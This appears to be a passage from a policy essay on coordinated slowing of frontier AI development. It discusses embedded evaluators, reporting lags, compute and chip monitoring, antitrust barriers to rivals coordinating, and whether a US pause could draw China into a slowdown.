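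The two lags also need different remedies. A firm that has stopped wants its rival to know, so it will cooperate with anyone who can confirm it. Its announcements may also shorten a detection lag if rivals believe them. A firm that is secretly sprinting wants to hide it, so catching it takes outside checks that the firm can't call off.

### Evaluators, measurements and computers

An evaluator embedded in a company could see a halted training run or a secret sprint as it happened. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the deployment lag. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and pacing, and to limit how far AI may take over its own development.

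Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is strong if evaluators are supposed to stop a company from doing something unsafe, but weaker if they only have to report how fast the company is going, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival punishes the company by starting to race.

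For that to work, the evaluators' findings have to reach rivals quickly. If the yearly risk is 3%, pacing survives a lag of up to 3.5 months, so a report every three months would be just often enough. The reports would also have to be informative even if companies redact as much as Anthropic did from METR's October assessment. An evaluator could publish a statement that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, without explaining how the company's models work.

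Slowing down together requires companies to agree on how to measure their pace. They do not yet have a measure that can settle even whether progress has sped up. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests show its Mythos models setting a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent acceleration as of August. IFP wants companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research. Computing power would be easier to measure, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

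Governments could also monitor the computers themselves, but a company's electricity use might barely change when it stops training, because it can use the same chips to serve customers. IFP proposes that government and industry develop ways to check what chips are doing, and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor chips without the other side's permission. These tools are still only planned, so companies that want to slow down now can't rely on them.

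### What rivals may tell each other

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among AI companies to improve their products more slowly could count as one. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's support. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

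The lawsuit came on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. Chatbot subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the case makes it awkward for companies to issue such statements, which are one of the few ways for rivals to learn that others are willing to slow down.

An antitrust exemption warrants suspicion because companies that agree to slow down can save money on research and worry less about being overtaken, so they might want such a deal even if the danger were small. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a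 formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

But more competition may not make AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. In their model, having fewer firms is sometimes better. Antitrust law usually aims for the opposite, and a merger would also give the remaining companies more power over everyone else.

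Guidance could help most with the exchange of information. Rivals that want to slow down together need to know how capable each other's newest models are and when they will come out, but this is some of their most commercially sensitive information. Each company could report it to an evaluator or a government agency, which would publish only whether any company had passed a certain level of capability. This arrangement wouldn't make an agreement to limit speed legal. A speed limit set by law would be safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

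### A slowdown that includes China

American companies could pace each other and still be overtaken by a Chinese one. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

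The two disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Even Amodei's year or two may be longer than the lead, which he put at less than a year in early 2025.

These numbers may overstate how much of its lead the United States would lose in a domestic slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. The effect on China would be smaller where its companies make advances independently, as DeepSeek did with some of the ideas behind o1.

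Whether China would respond to a pause by pausing depends partly on how bad it thinks an uncontrolled AI would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes one case in which the race is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to. Better information about the rival is most useful in that case. In another, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, and proof that the leader has stopped would only confirm that chance.

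A pause would also be a weaker signal than the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*, since the United States could resume at any time. China would need to know that American companies had stopped and were not about to start again. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. The two governments could use it to report an accident quickly, but confirming a pause would require inspections or monitoring that neither has accepted.
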